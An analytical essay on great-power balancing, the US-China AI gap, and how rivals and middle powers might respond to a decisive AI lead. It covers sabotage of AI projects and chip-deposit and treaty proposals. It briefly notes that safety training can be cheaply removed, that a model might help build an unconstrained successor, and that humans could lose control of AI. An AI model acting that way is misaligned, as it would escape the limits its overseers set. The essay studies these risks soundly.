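Russia has rearmed too, but it has used its forces mainly against Ukraine, and scholars disagree about whether that counts as resisting American power. In *Assessing the China-Russia Quasi-Alliance*, Lyle Goldstein (2026) puts much of the blame on Western policy. He thinks NATO's expansion probably prompted Russia's 2008 attack on Georgia and treats Ukraine as the last in a series of "perceived wounds" that included the bombing of Serbia and the invasion of Iraq.

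The diplomatic record partly supports him. In April 2008 NATO declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members, and Russia went to war with Georgia that August. In December 2021 Moscow demanded that NATO rule out Ukrainian membership and pull its forces back from the countries that had joined since 1997. Russia invaded Ukraine ten weeks later.

Other facts fit his account badly. When Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine was officially non-aligned, and the crisis had begun over a trade agreement with the European Union. Finland joined NATO in April 2023 and more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, yet Russia, which by then had few troops to spare, moved troops away from that border to fight in Ukraine. Putin had also published an essay in July 2021 arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. NATO's enlargement surely made Russia more hostile to the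 United States and more eager to work with China, but it does not seem enough to explain why Russia tried to conquer Ukraine. If the war was meant to weaken NATO's position, it backfired, because Finland and Sweden joined and the rest of Europe rearmed.

### A partnership without a defence pact

Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin announced a strategic partnership between Russia and China in April 1996, and the two countries signed a treaty of friendship in July 2001. Under the treaty, they must consult at once if either feels threatened, but neither has to fight for the other. In February 2022, three weeks before the invasion of Ukraine, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin said their countries' friendship had "no limits", but they still did not sign a defence pact.

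Russia and China each have a mutual defense treaty with North Korea, so neither avoids such pacts on principle. Russia signed its current treaty in June 2024. North Korea then sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight for Russia against Ukraine, while China has sent none.

A treaty may be too crude a test of how close two states are. Korolev (2024), in *The stadial model of alignment formation (SMAF)*, found more than 30 definitions of "alliance" and noted that scholars have called China and Russia everything from an "axis of convenience" to a "romance". He proposes a scale with three stages and seven indicators, which measures what two armed forces do together. The table outlines the scale and applies it to China and Russia.

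| Stage | What the two states do | China and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Build confidence and hold regular military consultations | Since the 1990s |
| Moderate | Transfer arms and technology, exchange personnel, exercise together regularly | Since the mid-2000s |
| Advanced | Integrate their commands, share bases, adopt a common defence policy | Mostly missing |

Korolev's earlier work put Russia and China on the border between the moderate and advanced stages. They have held more than 90 joint exercises since 2003, according to von Essen's *Joint military exercises signal deepening Russia-China strategic alignment*. Their bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019, including one near Alaska in July 2024. But Goldstein calls the relationship only a "quasi-alliance" because the two countries have no shared bases or standing joint command.

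The events of 1914 support Korolev's decision not to treat a treaty as essential. Britain had no defence pact with France, but their general staffs had been planning since 1906 how to move a British army across the Channel, and Britain fought. Evidence of similar planning between China and Russia is thin. The best example is a contract for Russia to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion, which a British think tank reported in September 2025. Soong argues in *China-Russia military cooperation targeting Taiwan could link European and Asia-Pacific* that the contract brings the two countries closer to an alliance because the training would be useful for invading Taiwan. The training would be useful for that, but Russia has sold China weapons for thirty years without offering to help use them.

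Russia could help China a good deal without fighting. Mastro expects Russia to strengthen China's own forces in peacetime and to act as a "strategic rear in wartime", according to APARC's *Deciphering the Nature of the Sino-Russian Military Alignment*. Oil and food could reach China across a land border that the American navy cannot blockade. The two countries are jointly developing a heavy-lift helicopter, according to The Diplomat's *Partners in Deterrence* (2025). Russian technology has sped up China's military modernisation, though ASPI's *The Sino-Russian partnership* (2026) notes that Russia provided some of it involuntarily.

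### What each has given up for the other

Trade between China and Russia grew from about $147 billion in 2021 to about $245 billion in 2024, then slipped in 2025. China bought oil that Europe no longer wanted and sold Russia cars, machine tools and electronic parts. Russian arms factories needed many of the tools and parts, and Russia could hardly have kept fighting on the same scale without this trade. But China got cheap oil and a market that Western companies had abandoned, so it was not making a sacrifice.

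China mostly held back when helping Russia would have hurt its own interests. It has refused to sell Russia finished weapons, which has offended the Russian foreign policy elite, according to Goldstein. In December 2023 Washington threatened to punish foreign banks that dealt with Russia's arms industry, and large Chinese banks soon began delaying or refusing Russian payments. In 2024 China traded about six times as much with the United States and the European Union as it did with Russia, so its banks had good reason to be careful.

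Russia has not given up much for China either. It has sold billions of dollars' worth of weapons to Vietnam and India, the two customers most likely to use them against China. Russia and India jointly developed the BrahMos, a supersonic anti-ship missile that worries Chinese planners. In 2014, when China moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam claims, Russian companies were exploring for oil and gas off the Vietnamese coast.

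Goldstein argues that Russia and China have shown this restraint because the American threat is not severe enough. Both countries have nuclear weapons, neither expects an American invasion, and a formal alliance might provoke the United States into doing more against them. Russia also worries about depending on a country whose economy is nearly nine times as large as its own. This seems right, and it fits their conduct in 2026. CEPA (2026), a Washington think tank, sees their muted responses to American military action in Venezuela and Iran as a sign of how reluctant they are to unite.

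### BRICS has members but no common enemy

A Goldman Sachs economist coined "BRIC" in 2001 as a label for four large, fast-growing economies. Their leaders held a first summit in 2009, and South Africa joined the following year. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates became members in January 2024, and Indonesia joined a year later. Argentina turned down its invitation after Javier Milei became president.

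BRICS has no joint forces and no defence clause, so it could check American power only through money. Its New Development Bank opened in Shanghai in 2015 and lends for projects such as roads and power stations. The bank raises money on international markets, and in March 2022, about a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, it suspended new lending to Russia. The founders also set up a $100 billion emergency fund, but a member can draw only 30 percent of its share unless it has a programme with the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has the most votes.

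Within BRICS, Russia has pressed hardest for a payment system that avoids the dollar, but at the Kazan summit in October 2024 the members agreed to little more than further study. India has said repeatedly that it does not want to replace the dollar. Russia and China already settle most of their trade in roubles and yuan, and they did not need BRICS for that. In April 2025 the dollar was still on one side of 89 percent of the world's currency trades.

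Enlargement has made it harder for BRICS to agree. In April 2025 its foreign ministers failed to issue a joint statement because Egypt and Ethiopia would not back a permanent Security Council seat for South Africa. At the Rio de Janeiro summit that July, which Xi skipped, the leaders criticised tariffs and the bombing of Iran without naming the United States. Trump still threatened an extra 10 percent tariff on countries that supported the group's "anti-American policies". The 2026 war on Iran put two members, Iran itself and the United Arab Emirates, on opposite sides. Foreign Policy's *Stop Saying the World Is Multipolar* calls such blocs "too heterogeneous to function as poles". BRICS fits that description, and its payment plans are at most soft balancing.

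### One pole, two or several?

If a coalition has not formed, China might still be a counterweight by itself. Whether it is depends on how scholars count poles.

Lind took the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 and expressed each one's economy and armed forces as a percentage of the leading state's. The middle half of these percentages gives a normal range for a great power. The table compares China, and the Soviet Union at its peak, with that range. The second row uses Beckley's measure.

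| Share of the leading state's level | Normal range | Soviet Union, 1970 | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, adjusted for prices | 17–45% | 44% | 130% |
| Output × output per person | 8–28% | 16% | 36% |
| Military spending | 23–105% | 100% | 32% |

Only China and the United States fall within or above the range on every measure, so Lind counts two poles. Lind later added, in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025), that a Russia strong enough to be a great power would have defeated Ukraine.

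The method makes good use of history, but its lower limit is less firm than it looks. Because the range covers the middle half of past cases, it excludes the bottom quarter, including some states that everyone considered great powers. Russia's military spending in 2024 was about 15 percent of America's, which is below the range but perhaps not below that of every past great power. Lind's list also includes six great powers for 1950 to 1990, a period nearly everyone calls bipolar. Lind considers the world bipolar today because of the large gap between China and whichever state comes third, and that gap is much harder to dispute.

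Brooks and Wohlforth require poles to be roughly matched, and they measure power by technology as well as wealth and arms. They found that American firms earned 53 percent of the world's profits in high-tech industries and Chinese firms 6 percent. The United States received $125 billion a year for the use of its intellectual property, and China almost $12 billion. They call the result "partial unipolarity", meaning that the American lead is smaller than in the 1990s but still decisive. These measures unduly favor their argument, because the Soviet Union earned very little from selling technology abroad, yet they count it as a pole. They reply that weapons were simpler then and that the Soviet army was stationed in the middle of Europe, but both points concern military power, which profits measure poorly.

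Walt sees a "lopsided multipolarity" in which China is already America's economic and military peer. In an earlier Foreign Policy column, *America Is Too Scared of the Multipolar World* (2023), he listed the other major powers as Russia, India, possibly Brazil, and Japan and Germany if they rearmed. His use of the term is closer to the ordinary one but hard to test, because he gives no threshold for what counts as a pole. Brooks and Wohlforth complain in *The Long Unipolar Moment?* that loose definitions make every period multipolar. They say that even Ukraine would qualify as a pole under a standard one of their critics proposed in the same piece.

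Lind's count seems the most useful for judging whether the United States faces a counterweight, because it is based on whether a state can sustain a serious contest with the leader, and the Soviet Union did so for decades with a weaker economy. If Lind is right, China is a counterweight even without a coalition. None of the three accounts treats China, Russia and BRICS as a single opposing bloc.

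Russia adds less to China's side than one might expect from its nuclear arsenal. In 2024 Russia and China together spent about $463 billion on their armed forces at market exchange rates, while the United States spent $997 billion and NATO's European members about $454 billion. Brooks and Wohlforth rightly argue that two regional powers do not add up to a global one, but the United States has to send its forces across an ocean to fight either of them. Simultaneous wars in Europe and Asia would strain it badly even if Moscow and Beijing had not coordinated them.

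The figures also depend on America's allies staying on its side. Chatham House's *Trump’s treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026) describes the alliances as under enormous strain and lists the deals that South Korea, Canada, Britain and Germany made with China early that year. But these deals were commercial, and South Korea and Britain had also joined an American-led group, launched in December 2025, that aims to reduce dependence on China for chips and the materials used to make them.

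### Was Waltz right after all?

Waltz forecast that new great powers would emerge, but he didn't say when. Of his candidates, only China has become one. Germany and Japan are finally spending more on arms, but this strengthens the American side.

The timing of China's rise also does not suggest that fear of American power drove it. China began its economic reforms around 1979, when the Soviet Union still existed and the United States was China's partner against it. Lind writes that the economy then doubled about every eight years until 2018. At that rate, an economy grows to 32 times its size in forty years, and so does its military budget if the government spends a constant share of output. China's share has stayed close to 2 percent for most of the time since the Cold War. Most of the increase in China's military spending therefore came from economic growth, though the rivalry with the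 United States explains what China bought.

The timing of the partnership with Russia is also the opposite of what Waltz's theory predicts. The partnership was weakest in the 1990s, when the American lead over both countries was largest, and became much closer after 2014 and 2022, when the lead over China had shrunk and both governments had worse quarrels with Washington. That pattern fits Walt's emphasis on threats. It also fits Brooks and Wohlforth's view that a smaller gap made defiance easier. The two explanations are hard to separate because the gap shrank while the quarrels worsened.

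A neorealist could answer that a poor country has to grow before it can balance, so China may have kept military spending at a steady share of output while it waited to become richer. The next decade or two should help to settle this. Lind expects Chinese growth to slow to 1 or 2 percent a year at best, and at that rate 2 percent of output will buy only slightly more each year. If China then raises the share to keep pace with American forces, Waltz's account of its motives will look much stronger than it does now. If it lets military spending level off while the United States is still ahead, the build-up was mostly a by-product of getting rich.

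## Would rivals act before an AI lead became decisive?

China could take thirty years to build forces against the United States because the American lead, though large, never threatened to become permanent. A lead in AI might leave rivals much less time. Decisive AI superiority, which AI writers call a decisive strategic advantage, is an AI lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition under which the leading state could also keep its position indefinitely. The United States had no such advantage after 1991, and nobody knows whether AI could provide one.

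### A lead that rivals could see coming

The United States became dominant in 1991 because its rival collapsed, so other states had no American rise to prevent. A state seeking decisive AI superiority would still be rising, and rivals with working nuclear arsenals could see it happening. On Fiammenghi's curve, that state would have to pass through the range of power in which other states are most likely to resist.

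A government that expects to be much weaker in a few years also has a reason to fight now, as some German generals argued about Russia in 1914.

But rivals might not get a clear warning. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show what the AI inside it can do. A small lead might also grow quickly, because AI helps develop better AI. A rival that waited for clear evidence might get it too late to respond.

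### How far behind is China?

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are probably four to eight months behind the best American ones. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the gap appeared to be only about two months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the hacking ability of the best AI models that anyone can download, which are mostly Chinese, with that of the best models that can't be downloaded. In July it estimated that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Chinese, came out in October, four months after the American Claude Mythos 5.

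Other measures give a very different impression. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that an earlier Kimi model scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall performance gap at about 3 percent.

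These figures can all be accurate, because the size of the gap depends on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 scored 96 percent on one mathematics contest and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI also combined its tests into a single scale, on which GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were roughly thirteen times DeepSeek's. At those odds, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the time a task that DeepSeek solved half the time.

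The gap also depends partly on what China gets from the United States. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones, although analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency. For this reason, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Secrecy matters more for a rival than a slowdown. If an American company kept its best model secret, Chinese companies could no longer learn from it, and Beijing might not know how far behind it was.

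The American lead in computing capacity is much larger. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. A study by the research group Epoch AI, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), estimates that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses the number of cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the site's buildings could use, then uses Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips. It puts Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. It projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

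A comparison of two sites is weak evidence about whole countries, but chip production also favours the United States. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory chips are one bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of them in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

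China can also get computing power from abroad, which makes its total hard to count. Stewart (2026) notes in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Washington could also shrink its own lead by selling chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

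A lead of four to eight months looks too short to be decisive at the present pace of research. But if AI made the leader's research ten times faster, an eight-month lead would equal nearly seven years of progress at the old pace. The state with more chips could run more AI systems as researchers, so the gap in computing capacity may be a better warning of a decisive lead than the gap between models.

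### What could a rival do?

Catching up is the safest option and the one China has mainly chosen. It has worked well so far, since Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips. It would stop working if the American lead began to grow by itself.

A rival could also try to negotiate limits. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks and the technology executives Schmidt and Wang doubt that a voluntary pause would hold, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and neither side could check that the other had stopped. Inspectors can examine a data centre they know about, but to rule out a secret one they might have to track most of the advanced chips in the country.

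Hendrycks and his co-authors expect sabotage to do what a treaty could not. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tries to gain complete dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, no state tries. They describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures:

1. Spies steal information about the project.
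2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training of the AI, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or aircraft destroy the buildings.
5. The rival threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The argument assumes that rivals would learn about a dangerous project in time and be able to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues think stopping it would be fairly easy, because data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles and underground ones would take three to five times as long to build. The argument also assumes that rivals would find the project intolerable whether or not its builders kept control of the AI, since losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would endanger the rivals.

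The last premise is the most persuasive, because it gives a rival a reason to act even if it trusts American intentions. The first is weaker because the same data centre can run a chatbot, design medicines and train a model that might give its owner control of the world, and a rival would have to tell these apart from outside. Mutual assured destruction, by contrast, has a clear trigger, since everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore recommend inspections, and suggest that AI inspectors could report whether a site is breaking the rules without revealing its other secrets.

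They also think that this form of deterrence already exists, but fear of sabotage has not stopped Americans from openly building a very large lead. Colossus 2 has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity. They might reply that China does not yet see this lead as a bid for dominance. But then the threat restrains nobody until a rival decides that the lead has become such a bid, and no one has said what would count as one.

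Sabotage also tends to delay a programme rather than end it. Stuxnet set Iran back, but Iran went on enriching uranium. An attack that destroyed chips would leave its target with the researchers, designs and money to start again.

### Would a rival go to war?

Writers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. They place a 2025 study by Zachary Burdette and co-authors for RAND, an American research institute, at the low end.

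An attack could be unlikely even if decisive AI superiority would be harmful. A rival has to believe three things before an attack makes sense: that such superiority is possible, that the United States is about to get it, and that Washington would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Patell and Guest point out that a real government might be unsure of all three. It might also expect to catch up later.

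An example with invented numbers shows how much this doubt matters. Suppose the rival would lose 1,000 units if all three fears came true. It would lose 10 units by resorting to covert sabotage, which has a 20 percent chance of preventing the larger loss. It would lose 200 by bombing the data centres, mostly because of the risk of a wider war, but this has a 40 percent chance of preventing the larger loss.

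| | Covert sabotage | Bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the rival | 10 | 200 |
| Benefit if all three fears are certain | 200 | 400 |
| Benefit if each fear is 50 percent likely | 25 | 50 |

A rival that is certain of all three fears has good reason to resort to sabotage or bombing. If each fear is only 50 percent likely, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are right is one in eight. At those odds, sabotage is still justified but bombing is not. So one can accept much of what Hendrycks and his co-authors say about sabotage and still expect no war. However, sabotage could start a war if the victim discovers it and retaliates.

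History gives some support to this view. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider extreme measures. They note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States attacked neither country, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and China in 1964. When the United States and Israel did attack a nuclear programme, in 2025, the target was Iran, which had no bomb to retaliate with. China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, but it would be attacking the United States, which also has a large nuclear arsenal.

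### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

If AI made Russia's and China's second-strike forces useless, both countries would lose one of their best reasons for tolerating a stronger state.

Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's power grid, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Only a "strategic monopoly", in which the rival could not retaliate, counts as decisive AI superiority.

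They suggest several ways AI might produce it. Better analysis of sensor data could make the ocean "transparent" and reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding. AI might also find mobile missile launchers, deceive the rival, or design a missile defence that could stop whatever survived a first strike. Superintelligence, by which they mean AI vastly better than humans at almost every mental task, could work on all of these at once, and on weapons nobody has yet thought of.

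The argument against an AI lead making a disarming strike possible is that the strike would have to succeed almost completely. Patell and Guest think that several demanding technical conditions would all have to hold before the likely harm from retaliation became bearable. As with the first strike on Russia that Lieber and Press modelled, a few surviving missiles could make the attack a disaster for the attacker.

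The attacker would also have to build what its AI designed. A network of ocean sensors or thousands of interceptors would need factories and probably years of work, and rivals would notice. They could respond with more missiles, decoys and better hiding places, partly designed by their own AI.

This makes it unlikely that a lead of a few months could neutralize a large nuclear arsenal. The argument is weaker for a lead equal to many years of progress, because AI might speed up manufacturing as well as design, and the rival would be planning its countermeasures with much worse tools.

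Russia and China may act before an AI lead becomes decisive, because a government does not need proof that it will lose its deterrent before it builds more missiles or puts them on higher alert. Building more missiles is probably the safest of its military options, since it involves no attack and needs no ally. Higher alert is more dangerous, because it leaves less time to recognise a false alarm.

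### Promises that must outlast the balance of power

The United States could also try to make its rivals less afraid. Patell and Guest examine a policy they call restraint, under which the United States would decide not to threaten other countries' survival even if AI made this easy. The hard part is getting rivals to believe that it would hold back.

One difficulty, called the power shift problem, is that the promise has to hold after the United States no longer needs anything from the states it made the promise to. The other, the type shift problem, is that a government that means well may change its aims once it has overwhelming power, or voters may replace it.

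Patell and Guest use game theory to show why ordinary promises fail the first test. If an aggressive American government would gain 100 by dominating its rivals and lose 20 in reputation by breaking a public promise, it would still have a net gain of 80. The promise can restrain such a government only if the government would lose at least 100 by breaking it, and a state that dominates the world may not care much about its reputation.

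An expensive gesture made in advance works even less well. If the United States spends 20 on one, it loses the money whatever it does later, so an aggressive government would pay it to avoid an attack and then dominate its rivals anyway.

The table compares some of their proposals on both problems.

| Measure | Does it hold after power has shifted? | Does it hold if American aims change? |
|---|---|---|
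| Regular diplomacy | Hardly, since talk is cheap | Gives rivals some warning of the change |
| Officials with a record of restraint | Hardly | No, since they may change or leave |
| A larger role for Congress before a first strike | Adds a small political cost | Partly, since more people must agree |
| AI systems trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | Only if nobody can remove the training | Only if nobody can remove the training |
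| American AI chips kept abroad as a deposit | Yes, if losing them outweighs the gain | Yes, on the same condition |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | Yes, if they work and replace most others | Yes, on the same condition |

The measures that the United States could adopt soon are mostly the weak ones, such as congressional checks on the use of force. The Trump administration held that it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025. An earlier bill would have required consultation for combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

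The chip deposit is more promising. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if it saw an American attack. An aggressive government would then have less to gain from attacking, whoever was president. But a country with powerful AI might become so rich that it could easily replace the chips, or it might attack the host at the same time as the rival.

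Weapons that cannot strike first would solve both problems in principle, because American intentions would no longer matter. In practice, the weapon would have to detect an attack, and its owner could try to fake one. Patell and Guest think a simpler limit, such as a missile that switches itself off over certain countries, would be harder to cheat, since the missile would only have to detect its own location. Rivals would still have to check that there were no other weapons.

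The same difficulty affects AI trained to refuse to attack anyone. Anyone with full access to a model can cheaply undo that training, and the model might help to build a successor without the same limits. Even if the AI kept refusing, people could use its scientific discoveries to build weapons. The inspections needed to reassure a rival could also show it which buildings to sabotage.

Patell and Guest also discuss automatic penalties, such as shutting down key American assets after a first strike. They find a partial precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. But it is much easier to design a penalty that binds the weaker party. The sanctions returned in 2025 against Iran, while the United States had left the agreement earlier without any such penalty.

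Still, a promise of restraint could help even if it weren't fully believable. In the example of sabotage and bombing, a rival that thought each of its three fears 50 percent likely valued sabotage at 25. If American measures persuaded the rival that Washington was only 20 percent likely to use its superiority against it, the third fear, that value would fall to 10, just enough to offset the downsides of sabotage. The promise would also need to hold only until the rival caught up. That might be soon if China stays a few months behind, but if the American lead kept growing, China would have to trust every later American government as well.

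## Would other states accept or resist a country with decisive AI superiority?

Unlike most governments, China is close enough to the United States in AI to consider catching up or sabotage. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips and China had about 15 percent, which left about 10 percent for everyone else. If the United States gained decisive AI superiority, countries such as Japan, Germany and India could not match it and would have to accept it or find some way to resist. Explanations of why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991 suggest what these countries might do.

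### From 1991 to AI

The simplest answer follows from the power-gap argument. Other states would have to accept a decisive lead, whatever they thought of it, because by definition no coalition could overcome it. This prediction could fail if governments doubted that the lead was real. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A government might resist because it thought the leader was bluffing. Governments might also obey a leader that only looked unbeatable, even though it could not have forced them to.

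Under Walt's theory, decisive AI superiority would make trust much more important. A state with that superiority would be overwhelmingly powerful and able to attack almost anywhere, and distance would not protect other countries. Of Walt's four components of threat, only the state's intentions could still reassure them. If the United States were that state, countries that trusted it would go along with it, and the others would want to resist whether or not they could.

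Other states would also gain more from siding with the leader as its AI became more useful. But a leader whose machines did most of the work would need partners less than the United States did after 1991, and could offer them worse terms. The United States needed its partners' factories, customers and bases, which gave it a reason to keep them satisfied.

Japan and India fear China, and Poland fears Russia. While those fears last, each has a reason to want American protection, and none will join the neighbour it fears in a coalition against the United States. But a decisive lead in AI might remove this motive. If the United States could disarm China and Russia, Japan and Poland would no longer need protection from them, and American power would be the main danger left.

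Domestic division does little to explain why Germany and Japan didn't balance against the United States in the 1990s, because no serious party in either country saw an American threat. It may explain more about how states respond to AI, since people disagree about how dangerous AI is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) predicts that some governments will treat it as a contest that only one state can win, and others as an ordinary technology. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. Germany overcame its reluctance to rearm within about three months of the invasion of Ukraine, but states might not have that long to respond to a fast-growing AI lead.

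| Explanation | Prediction once the lead is decisive | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Power gap | Everyone accepts it, willingly or not | Governments doubt the lead, or a rival steals or copies the AI |
| Perceived intentions | States that trust the leader accept it, and others resent it | The leader threatens a friendly state's territory or government |
| Economic gain | States accept it in return for useful AI | The leader cuts off access, or a rival offers something nearly as good |
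| Local rivalries | States seek protection from neighbours and do not combine | The leader frightens them more than their neighbours do |
| Domestic division | States drift into accepting it | A shock makes the danger obvious while they can still act |

All five explanations predict that most states would go along with the leader, so if most did, that would not show which explanation was right. If the lead were decisive, most of the reversals in the table would change what states wanted to do more than what they were able to do.

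### Resignation and trust

Prussia in 1812 and Germany after 1991 both accepted a stronger power, but only Prussia was waiting for a chance to escape. Prussia supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia because it could not refuse, and it turned on him in 1813 once he had lost his army. Germany cut its own army while American troops were stationed on its soil.

Military budgets and secret preparations usually show whether a government trusts the leading state or is only resigned to it. A decisive AI lead could hide the difference, because a resigned government would be afraid to prepare anything and might praise the leader as warmly as a trusting one would. The leader would then have to guess, and if it decided that others were only waiting for a chance to resist, it might monitor their laboratories and restrict their research. That would give even its friends a reason to resent it.

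Allies would also find it much harder to act on a loss of trust. When Trump threatened Denmark and Canada, they could still buy different weapons, find other customers and make agreements with each other. If one country had decisive AI superiority, an ally that stopped trusting it would probably just become resigned.

A leading state might even encourage misplaced trust on purpose. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a set of scenarios on the forum LessWrong, describes a nuclear power whose rivals discover that it is close to a decisive lead. It offers them token concessions, and they hold back from serious sabotage because they underestimate the danger. The nuclear power uses the extra months to secure its lead. The scenario is fictional, but the trade deals of 2025 show that governments will accept a poor bargain when refusing looks costly and the larger danger is uncertain.

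### Would there be time to organise?

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, an essay on the same forum, predicts that the outcome will depend mainly on speed. A state or company becomes dominant if it passes a self-sustaining level of power before others can recognise the threat, coordinate and respond. A ten-year transition to superintelligence would therefore be much less likely than a fast one to produce a dominant power. The essay cites Napoleonic France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan, which all did well until their expansion slowed and their enemies had time to combine.

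Speed surely matters, but the examples leave out cases in which a rising state's enemies had plenty of time and still lost. Qin's neighbours formed coalitions against it for nearly eighty years. A slow transition would give other states the chance to form a coalition, but quarrels and bribes could still break it up, as they have before.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) is the best-known account of the situation facing middle powers, which in this debate usually means every significant state except the United States and China. It assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI development. Once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so their lead grows. The race then ends with one superpower dominating the world, a losing superpower attacking first, or humans losing control of the AI.

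Middle powers have little influence over a superpower's AI development. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could slow a superpower down by refusing to supply chips or the machines that make them, but the paper predicts that the superpowers will build their own supply chains within "a handful of years". On a smaller scale, South Korea developed its own industry after Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to it in 2019, as Liu (2026) recalls in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to say exactly which AI research would trigger an attack, and it could not carry out the threat gradually.

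A middle power may therefore gamble on backing one superpower, which the paper calls the Vassal's Wager. For this to succeed, the patron has to win the race, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war, and then respect the sovereignty of a country that can no longer resist it. If each of these has an 80 percent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 41 percent.

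A country that stayed neutral in an AI race would still face some of the dangers of backing a side. Runaway AI would also harm neutral countries such as Switzerland, and a large nuclear war might too. An alliance mainly changes how the winner treats a country afterwards. Suppose a country has an 80 percent chance of decent treatment if it backed the winner, 50 percent if it stayed neutral and 20 percent if it backed the loser. If its patron is 80 percent likely to win, backing that patron gives the country a 68 percent chance of decent treatment, compared with 50 percent if it stays neutral. If the race is even, both choices give it a 50 percent chance.

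A state that supports the leader in AI is betting partly that the leader will reward its supporters if it wins. The United States had practical reasons to treat its allies well after 1991, since it might need them again. A state that needed no allies would have only gratitude or principle as reasons to keep its side of the bargain. This seems the weakest part of the bet, and the paper accepts that nothing would guarantee the ally's sovereignty.

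*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes special chips that a weaker state could hold and use to run the leader's model, without the leader being able to revoke access. The weaker state could use the model privately but could not copy it. However, the guarantee would cover only the model already on the chips, which would soon be out of date if the leader's AI kept improving.

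### A coalition of states outside the race

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes balancing through a treaty whose members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. States that continued dangerous research would face increasingly heavy penalties, up to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

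The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world output and world population. The European Union and India together would just meet both requirements, so the threshold is not unrealistic. All members would impose penalties simultaneously, which would spread the retaliation among them and make it harder for a superpower to coerce them one at a time.

This is a sensible answer to what went wrong in July 2025, when Japan, the EU and South Korea each settled with Trump within about a week. But governments that would not risk higher tariffs together are unlikely to promise in advance to isolate the American economy. The paper also admits that economic penalties may fail once a superpower thinks total victory is near. The coalition would therefore have to form while the danger still looked distant and its members had the least reason to make sacrifices for it.

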